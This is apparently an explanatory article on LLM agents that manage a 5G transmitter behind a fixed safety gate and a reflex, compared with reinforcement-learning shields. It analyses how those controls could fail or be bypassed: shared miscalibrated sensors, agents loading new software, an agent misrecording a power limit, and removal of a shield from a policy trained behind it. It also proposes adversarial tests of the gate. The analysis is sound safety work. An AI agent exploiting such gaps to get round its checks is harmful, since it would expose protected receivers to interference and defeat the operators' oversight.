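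An agent can also propose a mask, which stops the transmitter from using some of the narrow frequency blocks that make up a 5G signal. The gate checks a mask by subtracting the interference measured from those blocks. Lifting a mask is harder to check this way because a current measurement contains nothing from silent blocks, so the gate would need an earlier measurement of them.

The agents are too slow to be the only protection, so the system also has a reflex, a small program that doesn't use a language model and would still work if every agent had crashed. Every 100 milliseconds, it compares the latest interference estimate with the budget. If the estimate is too high, it applies a mask that the system prepared when it admitted the experiment. The reflex runs on a controller that Open RAN networks use for decisions taking between about 10 milliseconds and one second, according to I, Xu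 and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*.

### Shielding a learned policy

Nguyen and colleagues compare their gate to shielding, a method for reinforcement learning published in 2018. A shield is a monitor derived from a formal safety rule and a model of how actions change the situation. It checks every action and overrides any that would break the rule, whereas constrained learning keeps average interference below a limit.

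A shield sometimes has to look ahead. Suppose a radio must clear a channel within ten seconds of a radar's arrival, and its network needs four seconds to move. A check of only the current state could let the network keep transmitting for nine seconds, too long to meet the deadline. A shield that includes the moving time in its model forces the move by the sixth second. If the model wrongly puts the moving time at two seconds, the shield acts two seconds too late.

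As with other fixed checks, the evidence for a shield remains valid after the radio is retrained. But a radio that has always trained behind a shield may not have learned to avoid the forbidden actions unless its training penalised blocked proposals. Removing or bypassing the shield could then be more dangerous than if the radio had trained without one.

### Ten trials with an emulated satellite receiver

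The Northeastern experiment used a real 5G transmitter and a two-metre indoor radio link at 10 GHz, but the satellite ground station was simulated. A spectrum analyser measured the signal at a lower frequency, and software estimated what the station's dish would have received. The experiment assumed the same receiver and the same limit, 10 dB below the noise, as the opening example of an interference budget, so the budget was again −111.3 dBm.

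The transmitter produced its signal at 3.58 GHz, and a converter subtracted that frequency from 13.58 GHz to reach 10 GHz. The subtraction reverses the order of frequencies, so energy that leaked above the original channel appeared below the new one, where the emulated station was receiving. The researchers caused a violation by switching the 5G network to full power and full bandwidth. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, had to detect the violation, trace it to the reversed spectrum and propose a fix.

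They succeeded in all ten trials. The interference figures below come from one representative trial:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Interference when detected | 6.75 times the budget (8.29 dB over) |
| Interference after the agents' mask | 0.496 times the budget (3.05 dB under) |
| Agents' loop, from detection to verification | 73.74 seconds (sum of the median times for four stages) |
| Interval between reflex checks | 100 milliseconds |
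| Reflex's own computing time | 0.14 milliseconds on average |
| Achievable data rate kept | 76.04 percent |
| Data rate kept after a shutdown | None |

At 6.75 times the budget, the interference was about two thirds as strong as the receiver's own noise. The mask removed 93 percent of the interference but reduced the network's data rate by about a quarter.

The comparison with a shutdown favors the agents. The reflex's prepared remedy was also a mask, so it too might have kept much of the data rate, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report testing the reflex alone. They acknowledge that engineers could script each of the calculations, and argue that agents are useful when no script fits the situation. The trials did not test that advantage, because all ten used a fault that the researchers had chosen and understood. Ten successes in ten independent trials also show only that the success rate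 for this fault is at least 74 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

### Exposure during the agents' loop

No satellite service was at risk, but the emulated receiver was probably over its interference budget for most of the 74 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues credit the agents' mask with reducing the interference from 6.75 to 0.496 times the budget. If the reflex had applied its own mask within a fraction of a second, the agents should have had little left to correct. They do not report that the reflex acted in any trial, or how long the interference stayed above the limit. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can repair a violation, but provides no direct evidence that the reflex protects the incumbent until they do.

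The reflex is designed to act within 200 milliseconds of sensing, which would have cut the exposure by a factor of more than 300 if the measurements had been fresh. If the analyser delivered a reading only every five seconds, the reflex would check the same reading 50 times, and a violation could last more than five seconds. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the response depends on the sensing delay but do not give the analyser's measuring rate.

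Whether an agent loop of 74 seconds is fast enough depends on the incumbent. The 3.5 GHz databases have 300 seconds to clear a channel after a sensor detects a naval radar, but the 5 GHz Wi-Fi rules allow only ten seconds.

### Can the agents weaken protection?

Nguyen and colleagues designed the system so that agents "can improve outcomes but never weaken the zone's protection guarantee". A fixed gate makes this much more plausible than instructing the agents would, but it holds only under four conditions, and the ten trials tested none of them.

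The first is accurate sensing. The gate and the reflex both use measurements from the same analyser, converted with the same calibration, so an error there makes both fail. If the calibration read 9 dB too low, interference at 6.75 times the budget would appear as 0.85 times the budget. The reflex would not act, the gate would detect no violation, and another measurement with the same instrument would repeat the error. The calibration also assumes fixed antenna positions, so moving an antenna could invalidate it. An independent sensor near the incumbent would help more than a second reading from the same analyser.

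The budget must also be right. The demonstration gave the whole budget to its only transmitter, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the coordination of several experiments sharing a budget to future work. The gate's prediction can also be wrong, because it assumes that interference changes by the same factor as power, but some amplifier distortion rises by about 3 dB for every 1 dB of extra power. If such distortion put interference at 0.4 times the budget, the gate would predict 0.8 times the budget after a 3 dB increase in power, when the true figure would be about 3.2 times.

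The gate must also control every route to the transmitter. In each trial of the experiment, the researchers changed the network's settings and the interference exceeded the budget, so the change reached the transmitter without the gate stopping it. The gate is designed to check commands from the agents, and the reflex has to deal with everything else. Some of the agents' commands are also harder to check than others. The Experiment Steward can load a new software image and rewrite configuration files. The gate validates these operations, but it cannot predict what new transmitter software will do by multiplying or subtracting measured power. A power limit in hardware would cover these cases as well.

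Finally, the limits must match the written rules. The Policy Interpreter, a language-model agent, turns each request into a grant, and the orchestrator derives the reflex's threshold and prepared mask from that grant. Suppose an agreement sets a limit of −111.3 dBm across 36 MHz, and the agent records it as −111.3 dBm in each megahertz. The station could then receive 36 times the permitted power without triggering a reflex that uses that threshold. CoRaL contains similar errors made by hand. The zone can guard against such errors by keeping the incumbent's limit in a file that no agent can change and having a person check it. Nguyen and colleagues list formal verification of the interface between the agents and the gate as future work.

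### Tests that give the gate something to stop

Nguyen and colleagues report no case in which the gate refused a proposal. The XG radio trial at Fort A.P. Hill left the same gap 20 years earlier. A useful test would replace the agents with a program written to propose harmful changes, such as lifting a mask too soon or raising power in small steps. It would also feed the gate old or miscalibrated measurements, and record how long interference to the incumbent stayed over budget.

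SPECTRA-GOV is a simulated system that adds up the interference at protected receivers and decides which transmitters may operate. In its original evaluation, which ran 10,000 scenarios in each of three regions, it reportedly protected the incumbents every time. This result was misleading because the test was easy. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri, 2026) later explained that the scenarios did not deliberately place any transmitter on an incumbent's frequencies. The original code also calculated distances wrongly, combining degrees of latitude and longitude with altitude as if they were the same unit.

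They corrected the distances and created seven classes of scenario, each with 10,000 runs. Protection was still 100 percent where no frequencies overlapped, and 99.47 percent where most transmitters overlapped the incumbent's band. It fell to 90 percent in the hardest class, where one transmitter was within about 2 km of the incumbent and covered its whole band.
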